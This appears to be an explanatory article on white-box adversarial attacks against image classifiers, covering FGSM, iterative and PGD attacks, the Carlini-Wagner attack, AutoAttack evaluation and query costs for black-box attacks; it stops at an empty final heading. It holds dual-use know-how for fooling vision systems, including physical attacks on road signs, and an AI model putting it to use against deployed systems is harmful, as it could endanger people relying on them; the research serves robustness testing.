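# Adversarial examples against image recognition: white-box attacks and how they fare under changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting

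## What is an adversarial example, and what is a parametric distortion?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, although a person would still read the input correctly. The best-known examples are photographs. For instance, a network labels a picture of a panda correctly, but labels it as something else after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for most people to notice. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since 2013 and are still studying it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is about the type of network that has long been standard for images.

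Most methods for computing an adversarial pattern start with complete knowledge of the network and one fixed image file. But when a camera is filming, its distance and angle and the lighting change from frame to frame. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about how much of a threat adversarial examples remain under these changes.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a long list of numbers. Each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which many programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An image classifier is a function $f$ that turns this list $x$ into one score per class. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that usually means a thousand scores. The label is the class with the highest score, or in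 the notation of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*,

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

A last step called softmax commonly turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training sets the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine how pixel values become scores. It uses a loss function to measure how wrong an output is, usually the cross-entropy loss $J(x,y) = -\log p(y|x)$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that the loss depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Training computes the slopes for the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can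 keep the weights fixed and compute the slopes for the pixel values instead. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x J$, has 150,528 entries, and the sign of each shows whether brightening or darkening that value would make the true class less probable. Attack algorithms differ mainly in how they use these slopes.

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The decision boundary between two classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of points where their scores are equal, $f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0$. Class $i$ scores higher on one side of it and class $j$ on the other. To change a label, an attacker has to move the image across a boundary, so it is useful to know how far away the nearest one is.

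### How large is a small change?

Formally, $x'$ is an adversarial example for a correctly labelled image $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{k}(x') \ne \hat{k}(x).$$

The difference $x' - x$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a distance, and the choice of distance matters. The L-infinity distance, or max norm, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

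If an attacker changes the four pixels of a grey image from 100, 150, 200 and 50 to 103, 147, 203 and 47, the L-infinity distance is 3 and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 3^2} = 6$. Changing only the first pixel, from 100 to 106, also gives an L2 distance of 6, but the L-infinity distance doubles to 6. The two measures differ much more in an image of realistic size, where moving all 150,528 values by 3 keeps the L-infinity distance at 3 but gives an L2 distance of about 1,164.

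*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for limiting the change to each value. An image file with 8 bits per value already discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should give the same answer when every change is smaller than that. This argument doesn't justify larger limits, which only roughly approximate the condition that matters, that a person still reads the image correctly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, with no limit on the size of the change. For example, stickers on a road sign are a large change by either distance, but drivers would still read the sign correctly.

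### Discovery, and why it was a surprise

Attackers were evading classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists work from 1988 among the early instances, and credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 that gradients are an effective way to build inputs that evade classifiers.

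*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) illustrates an attack on a support vector machine, a simpler classifier than a deep network, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in scans of 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers followed the gradient to alter a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels, or about 6 per pixel. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. In a more practical test, they disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords common in harmless ones, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

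Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They picked a wrong label $l$ for an image $x$ and searched for the smallest perturbation $r$, in L2 distance, that made the network label $x + r$ as $l$ while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They did not fix a budget for $r$. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled every one an ostrich. The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two grey levels out of 255.

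Searching for the smallest perturbation yields an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues had pointed out that a defender can defeat such an attack by slightly adjusting the decision threshold, and they advised attackers to keep increasing the perturbation until the classifier is confidently wrong.

This surprised people because these networks did well on new photographs, and people assumed they would also cope with tiny changes to a familiar one. Tests with random changes seemed to support this. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on handwritten digits, each with an error rate of about 2% on clean test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Perturbations of about the same average size, but computed for each network, raised it to 100%. In a related test, about half the digits were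 still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them.

A linear score shows why an adversarial change has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who knows the weights can change every value by $\epsilon$ so that all the changes push the score the same way, shifting it by $\epsilon m n$. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as many tiny changes to the input adding up to one large change in the output. Random noise pushes the score up at some pixels and down at others, so its expected effect is zero, and if the weights are of similar size its typical effect grows only as $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The attacker's effect is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is roughly 388 for an image with 150,528 values.

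Deep networks are not linear, but the estimate is still fairly accurate for them. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the decision boundary is nearly flat around the image, noise in a random direction must be on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where $d$ is the number of input values. The factor was about 400 for the ImageNet networks in their experiments. Searching for a perturbation, even if only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, reduces the factor to $\sqrt{d/m}$. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which can still be hard to notice. The researchers' measurements on four combinations of network and dataset were within about 10% of this prediction on average.

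### Kinds of attack, and kinds of target

Attacks vary in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's architecture, weights and gradients. NIST also includes the training data, and acknowledges that assuming this much knowledge is a very strong assumption. Such attacks are studied mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attack uses the model's answers to queries, or a substitute model that the attacker trains, without access to the original model's internals. Many attacks fall between the two, such as those where the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

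Attacks also vary in what counts as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen beforehand. With a thousand classes, the two can differ widely in difficulty and consequence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, observe that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, so they also aimed for the class that the network rated least likely, which might turn a dog into an aeroplane. The meaning of "targeted" can differ between fields. Biggio and Roli reserve it for attacks on a particular user or set of inputs, whatever wrong label results.

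Finally, attacks differ in whether the attacker controls the exact numbers that enter the model. In a digital attack, the attacker writes the perturbation directly into the image file. In a physical attack, the perturbation is on a real object, as a print, a sticker or a pair of spectacle frames, and reaches the model through a camera. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) lists the difficulties this creates: the camera may fail to register a very faint pattern, the printer reproduces colours imperfectly, and the attacker cannot alter the background, which changes with the viewpoint. These distinctions are independent, and *Catastrophic Child’s Play* treats them as separate dimensions. Many physical attacks are also white-box and targeted. The attacker computes the pattern with full access to the network and then prints it.

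The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the target is a classifier or a detector. A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, so the object must already be framed. A detector receives a full scene, finds boxes around the objects in it and labels each box. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), many detectors divide the scene into a grid or slide a window across it and make a separate prediction for each region. As a sign moves within the frame, it falls in different regions, which are processed with different weights, and a perturbation has to work for all of them. NIST also rates detectors as harder to attack, because the attack must succeed in several boxes of different scales. Unlike a classifier, a detector can also fail by drawing no box at all, which may be as bad as a wrong label for a car approaching a stop sign. Fooling a classifier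 on cropped signs is therefore weak evidence that the attack would fool a car, which has to find the sign first.

### Parametric distortions

A parametric distortion is a change to an image that a few numbers describe completely. Rotation in the image plane takes one number, the angle. Uniform brightening and scaling also take one each, and a shift takes two. $T_\theta(x)$ denotes the image $x$ after a distortion with parameters $\theta$. For a solid object, it is more natural to use parameters that describe the scene rather than the image file, such as six numbers for the camera's position and orientation and a few more for a lamp.

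A digital attacker may set each of 150,528 values separately, whereas someone who may only rotate the picture controls one number, the angle. Most perturbations that an attack algorithm finds cannot be produced by rotation. Yet a rotation can be an enormous change by the distances defined above, and so can a shift. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The L-infinity distance is then 255, the largest possible, although a person would call it the same pattern. Ordinary photographs are smoother, but pixel values also change sharply when any crisp edge moves. A perturbation budget of a few grey levels therefore excludes most changes of viewpoint, and a classifier that withstood every perturbation within the budget might still fail on a tilted photograph.

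An attacker might use a distortion as the attack itself, by searching for an angle or lighting under which the network misclassifies an unaltered object. More often, distortions are an obstacle to the attacker, who computes $x'$ for one view. The camera then captures $T_\theta(x')$ for some $\theta$ that nobody chose, and the attack succeeds only if the label is still wrong. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) tested rotations, shifts, changes of scale, changes in the mean pixel value and noise. Noise fits the definition loosely, since one number sets its strength but every pixel receives its own random draw.

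### The claim that attacks pose little practical threat

By 2017, researchers had raised two doubts about the practical importance of adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues noted that finding a worst-case perturbation requires full knowledge of the model, which may be hard to obtain in practice. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed printed stop signs from different distances and concluded that a self-driving car would misread an altered sign only from a small range of distances, so it would read the sign correctly in most frames as it approached.

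Together, these doubts amount to the claim that an attack poses little practical threat if it needs the model's internals and one exact view. Lu and colleagues were more cautious than their title. They asked whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under many or most viewing conditions, and saw a good prospect of reducing the phenomenon to "a curiosity with little practical impact" only if nobody could. Athalye, writing for OpenAI, replied within about a week, on 17 July 2017. Athalye acknowledged that enlarging an ordinary adversarial image by a factor of 1.002 could restore the correct label, but presented images built to stay misclassified across random changes of scale and angle.

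## How does a white-box attack compute the perturbation?

Both sides of that exchange used gradients to make their images, but gradient attacks can have either of two goals. Some look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. Others set a limit on the perturbation's size in advance and look for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most. The choice affects how much computation the attack takes and how easily the pattern is disrupted, which matters when a camera photographs the pattern before the network classifies it.

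### The L-BFGS search

In symbols, the problem that Szegedy and colleagues set themselves, for an image $x$ with $d$ values and a wrong label $l$, is

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d.$$

The condition on the label is awkward for an optimizer, because the label changes abruptly at the decision boundary and provides no slope to follow anywhere else. They therefore replaced it with the loss for the wrong label, which falls smoothly as that label becomes more probable:

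$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\|_2 + J(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d.$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the length of the perturbation $r$ is penalized. If $c$ is too large, the optimizer keeps $r$ so short that the label stays the same. If $c$ is too small, the label changes but $r$ is longer than necessary. The attacker solves the problem for several values of $c$ and keeps the shortest perturbation that changes the label. This would give the exact answer for a convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with no separate dips. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the search may miss a shorter perturbation.

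L-BFGS, the optimizer that gives the attack its name, uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the gradient is changing, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. Every step needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network, and every value of $c$ needs many steps. Goodfellow and colleagues mention this heavy computation as one reason earlier researchers could not experiment much with training on adversarial examples. The attack's advantage is that its perturbations are very small.

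### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a cheaper attack, and their linear account of adversarial examples suggested one. If the loss is nearly linear around the image, then for a small perturbation $\eta$

$$J(x+\eta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_i \eta_i g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for pixel value $i$. When no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, each term of the sum is largest if $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$. The adversarial image is therefore

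$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The attack costs a single gradient computation. In the best-known demonstration, a change of one grey level per value was enough to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, mislabel a photograph of a panda.

The method is fast, but it is coarse because it discards the sizes of the slopes. It changes almost every pixel by the full budget, even those that hardly affect the loss. Some early results also needed large budgets. On handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, about 64 grey levels, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues defended that budget on the grounds that each pixel of a digit is essentially either ink or blank, and people can still read the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs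 in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

### The linear case in numbers

An idealized example shows how so crude a method can work. This is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that the true class leads a rival class by a score that is a weighted sum of $d = 150{,}528$ pixel values, and that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each value by one grey level, so $\epsilon = 1/255$. If every change follows the sign of its weight, or every change opposes it, the score moves by

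$$\epsilon \times 0.01 \times d = \frac{0.01 \times 150{,}528}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical movement is

$$\epsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{d} \approx 0.015.$$

The ratio between the two is again $\sqrt{d}$. Softmax turns a lead of $s$ into odds of $e^s$ to 1, so a shift of 5.9 can cancel the lead of a true class that the network rated about 366 times as probable as the rival. The random change alters those odds by about 1.5%. Even if the image could accommodate random changes as large as the full range from black to white, they would typically move the score by only 3.9.

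An attack can move the score further on a larger image because the budget limits the change to each value separately, while the effects of those changes add up. With the same weights, an attack on a 784-pixel digit would move the score by only 0.03. If the weights instead shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$, random noise has the same effect on images of every size, but the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which still grows with the size of the image.

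For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method gives the best attack within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rate rose to 99%.

### Many small steps

A deep network is only approximately linear, and the slopes at the original image become less accurate as the image moves. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. With pixel values from 0 to 255, their basic iterative method is

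$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N,y))\}.$$

If a pixel value falls outside the budget or the legal range, the clipping function replaces it with the nearest permitted value. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" uses $\alpha = 1$, so each step changes a value by one grey level. The number of steps is the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. A budget of 16 grey levels therefore requires 20 steps and about 20 times as much computation as the fast method.

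For a targeted attack they replaced the true class $y$ with the least likely class, $y_{LL}$, and reversed the direction of the steps:

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N,y_{LL}))\}.$$

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the three methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the network Inception v3. The fast method roughly halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget, 2 grey levels, and raising the budget to 32 made little further difference. Accuracy approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognize the pictures either. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than the fast method at budgets below 48, and the least-likely-class method caused errors on most images at fairly small budgets. The iterative perturbations were much finer and left the content of the picture intact,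 but their fineness made them easier for a camera to destroy.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed these methods within a standard optimization technique, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ in a permitted set $S$ that makes the loss as large as possible, by repeating

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\big).$$

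The projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point in the permitted set. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, this is the same clipping that Kurakin and colleagues used. The main practical difference is that Mądry and colleagues ran the attack many times, starting from random points in the permitted set.

Mądry and colleagues used random restarts to test whether a single run of PGD was likely to miss a much better attack. For individual test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising. The resulting perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD, but acknowledged that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks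 would not find.

This evidence comes from runs that continue until the loss levels off. Shorter runs can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks, none of them retrained to resist attacks except in a separate comparison. They limited the L2 length of the perturbation to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than a fifth of a grey level per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image. After 10 steps of PGD, ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer network, still gave the right label to 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. After 200 steps, the figure was 8.4%, and the recorded computing time had risen from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

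### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the search for the shortest perturbation and changed two parts of it. First, they replaced the cross-entropy loss with a function of the scores before softmax. For a target class $t$ it is

$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this equals the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, and becomes zero once the target's score is at least as high. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target's score exceeds every other class's by $\kappa$, which gives the attacker some of the safety margin that Biggio and colleagues recommended.

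Their second change concerned the limits on pixel values. Clipping interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel value as $x'_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The optimizer can then adjust $w$ freely to solve

$$\min_w \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,h(x').$$

They compared seven possible functions for the second term, and the best gave perturbations about a third as long as the worst. Cross-entropy did poorly because its gradient varied so much during the search, averaging about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore far too large near the end, where the optimizer's steps made the target label more likely but did little to keep the perturbation short.

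The attack takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, or 200,000 steps in total, although most searches had nearly converged after 1,000. They described their attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for the L2 and max-norm distances. But no attack took longer than a few minutes on any image, which is fast enough for someone preparing a single poster or sticker.

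Carlini and Wagner also built a max-norm version of their attack and compared it with the gradient sign methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded. The table shows the average budget on the 0-to-1 scale, where 0.004 is one grey level, and each attack's success rate.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely class |
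|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner, max norm | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The choice of algorithm matters greatly when the attacker wants a chosen label, but hardly matters for an untargeted attack on an undefended network, where one gradient step is enough. The L2 version's untargeted perturbations had an average length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest predicted boundary. A length of 0.32 is small, equal to that of changing about 6,700 of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 image, or 2.5%, by one grey level each.

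When the perturbation is this small, saving the image can undo the attack, because the optimizer works with continuous numbers but an image file stores whole grey levels. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results and, where rounding weakened the attack, repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. A fast gradient sign attack with a perturbation limit of 0.1 rarely needs this repair.

The attack targeted defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly reduced attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the scores before softmax about 80 times larger, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Earlier attacks therefore had no gradient to follow, although adversarial examples still existed close to the images. The new attack used the scores directly and succeeded on every image.

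### Where the linear picture fails

The results for chosen targets show the limits of the linear account, since a single step would do as well as many if the network were linear across the whole budget. More direct evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues, who found that as the budget grew, successful perturbations resembled the gradient at the original image less and less, and some pointed partly against it.

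Most image networks of that period were piecewise linear, which means that the space of images divides into many small regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every region that a straight line passes through. It reports that the line from an image to its fast gradient sign version crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

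That conclusion seems too strong, because a path with many slight bends can be almost straight. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found that the target's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This fits the other evidence if the main difficulty is choosing the direction. The score may be close to linear along a good direction, but the gradient at the starting point does not reliably point that way.

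Huang and colleagues measured both effects separately. Let $M$ be the true class's lead over its nearest rival, and $L$ the drop in that lead that the gradient predicts for the full budget. In a linear network the attack would succeed whenever $M$ was smaller than $L$. For a real network they wrote

$$\frac{\text{remaining lead}}{L} = \frac{M}{L} - 1 + \text{shortfall} - \text{drift}.$$

The shortfall is the part of the predicted drop that a single step does not achieve, and the drift is the further drop that many steps achieve, both as fractions of $L$. A single step exceeded the linear prediction in only 7% of 39,172 pairs of network and image, so the prediction is usually too high for one step. Repeated steps can make up the shortfall by changing direction. In 600 saved perturbations, the drift rose very closely with the part of the gain that came from directions at right angles to the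 first step.

Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points of their apparent robustness when the attack went from 10 steps to 200, while one, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2. The share of images that survived the 10-step attack barely helped predict which networks' robustness would fall sharply at 200 steps.

### Why do such directions exist?

The algorithms find harmful directions, but the way they work doesn't explain why trained models have so many. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling would almost never hit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to explain them without such pockets. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this linear explanation the generally accepted one, but proposed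 instead that a boundary can separate the classes correctly and still be tilted so that it passes very close to real images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the directions carry real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y\,\phi(x)$ is clearly positive. It is robust if the correlation remains positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

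$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\; y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not people can perceive it. An attacker can then reverse the faint features without changing the visible ones.

Their main experiment tested whether such features exist. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels had been drawn at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label,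 so relying on the visible features would lead the network to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a more robust network used, and reported that ordinary training on these images gave considerable robustness. This result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with a budget of 8/255. Their network was 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for one trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training.

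*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

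A more recent explanation is that networks are vulnerable because of superposition. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. ResNet-18, for example, computes a thousand ImageNet scores from 512 numbers. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the interference stays manageable on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this explanation in toy models and found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. The experiments on ResNet-18 could test only the second effect, because no method was available to control superposition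 directly. The evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability is therefore weaker for full-sized networks than for toy models.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that another researcher had built adversarial examples that did not exploit non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. To tell them apart from other adversarial examples, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. A perturbation that changes a feature of the data should affect the copies too, whereas a bug should affect only the original. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the perturbations made with small budgets were bugs, while most of those made with larger budgets manipulated shared features.

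The distinction also affects how well an attack withstands distortion. Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. The network had seen the same kinds of distortion in training, and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so the figures may not hold for photographs of real objects. They do show that not every perturbation computed from a gradient is fragile.

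### The standard test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers test a proposed defence by attacking it, and a badly tuned attack makes the defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses of ordinary PGD. Its fixed step size may be wrong for the network, and it usually follows the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish, as it did with defensive distillation.

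Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. A second version also replaces the loss with the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)},$$

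where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't hide its gradients simply by having large scores.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no parameters for the user to set. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a variant of the ratio above to aim for nine different target classes. The third, FAB, is another white-box attack and also has nine targets. These three attacks run for 100 steps at a time. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that only spoils the gradients.

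Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Auto-PGD's average advantage over well-tuned PGD was only one or two points, so AutoAttack's benefit comes largely from catching cases where a single attack fails badly. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, also treats it as a minimal test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best-known estimate from any attack.

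AutoAttack and long runs of PGD were still the usual tests in 2025 and 2026. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses AutoAttack to rank 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet. Some tests reported as AutoAttack run only part of it. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) follows what it describes as established practice and runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks, with budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels.

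Undefended models hardly withstand these attacks. Much of the recent work tests CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions and that many larger systems use to process images. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), AutoAttack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.00% on ImageNet and to an average of 2.69% over 15 datasets. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports accuracy below 3% on photographs of everyday objects after 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels, whichever loss the attack used.

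Huang and colleagues had to use an unusually small budget to compare undefended networks in their max-norm tests, because with larger budgets too many networks failed even the short attack. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.375 of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

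## Why is most research white-box, and how well do attacks work without access to the model?

Nearly all the attacks described so far need the model's weights, which the owners of commercial systems rarely publish. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes gradient-based optimization as the typical way to make adversarial examples. Researchers assume access to the weights partly because it saves work and partly because it makes the test stricter, so the assumption doesn't imply that an attacker without the weights would fail.

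### The price of a gradient

With the weights, one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for all 150,528 pixel values, at the cost of a few ordinary predictions. Someone who can only submit images and read the scores has to estimate each slope separately. The textbook method is the central difference,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x+he_i,\,y)-J(x-he_i,\,y)}{2h},$$

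where $e_i$ changes only pixel value $i$ and $h$ is a small step. Each slope takes two queries, so a single gradient takes 301,056. The 20 steps of the basic iterative method would need about six million queries, or a week at ten queries per second.

This comparison explains why researchers prefer white-box attacks, but it overstates the difficulty of attacking without access to the model, because an attacker doesn't need every slope. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker who accepts a larger perturbation can search a random 1% of the dimensions. Estimating each gradient by central differences would then take about 3,000 queries.

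Kurakin and colleagues listed the white-box assumption as a limitation of their experiments with printed photographs, but said it let them use one Inception v3 network throughout instead of training another. They expected the results to extend "trivially" to attackers without access to the model, but did not test this in detail. Their evidence was a demonstration in which a phone app recognized a printed picture of a washer but misclassified altered prints of it.

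### Testing against an informed attacker

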